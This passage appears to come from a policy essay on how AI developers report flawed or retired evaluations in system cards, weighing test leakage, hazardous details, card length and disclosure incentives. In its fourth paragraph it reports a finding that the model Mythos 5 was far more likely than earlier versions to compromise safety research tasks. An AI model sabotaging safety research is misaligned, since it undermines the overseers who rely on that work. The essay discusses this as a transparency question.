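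A notice can leak test content. To explain convincingly why a task is unfair, a developer may have to print the question, and future models may then train on it. Reed and colleagues think that a single example carries much less risk than a whole benchmark. A leak does little harm if the developer has retired the test for good. It matters more if the sound questions will return in a revised version, but the developer can then publish the number and type of faults without the questions.

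Details of biological and chemical tests could also help people do harm. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave hazardous information out of its report if it gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. This is reasonable for test questions and laboratory methods, but most information about flaws needs no such protection. For example, OpenAI could have said how many of the 20 problems in OPQA, its retired test of AI research skill, were impossible to solve, and this would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

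System cards are already long. Samadi notes that the Claude 4 card runs to 124 pages and warns that length "can create its own opacity". McCaslin and colleagues found that a developer can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, but a few sentences on each of dozens of tests would make a card much longer. A list of dropped tests would take far less space. Of the 36 tests traced earlier, 17 disappeared between the GPT-5.5 card and the Astra card, so OpenAI could have given a reason for each on a single page.

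Developers that admit flaws may also put themselves at a disadvantage. Simula criticised Anthropic for putting worrying safety results beneath a reassuring headline, but it knew about those results because Anthropic had published them. One was the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A company that had left out the finding would have avoided the criticism. Honest developers would be at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to make the same disclosures, which is an argument for a common rule over voluntary promises.

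A rule that required developers to disclose only the flaws they knew about could make the problem worse, because it would give them a reason not to look for any. STREAM partly avoids this by giving full credit only to developers that say whether they checked the answer key. A rule on retired tests would also need to require more than a reason for retiring them, because a developer could comply by writing only "saturated". Requiring the new model's score as well would let readers check that claim.
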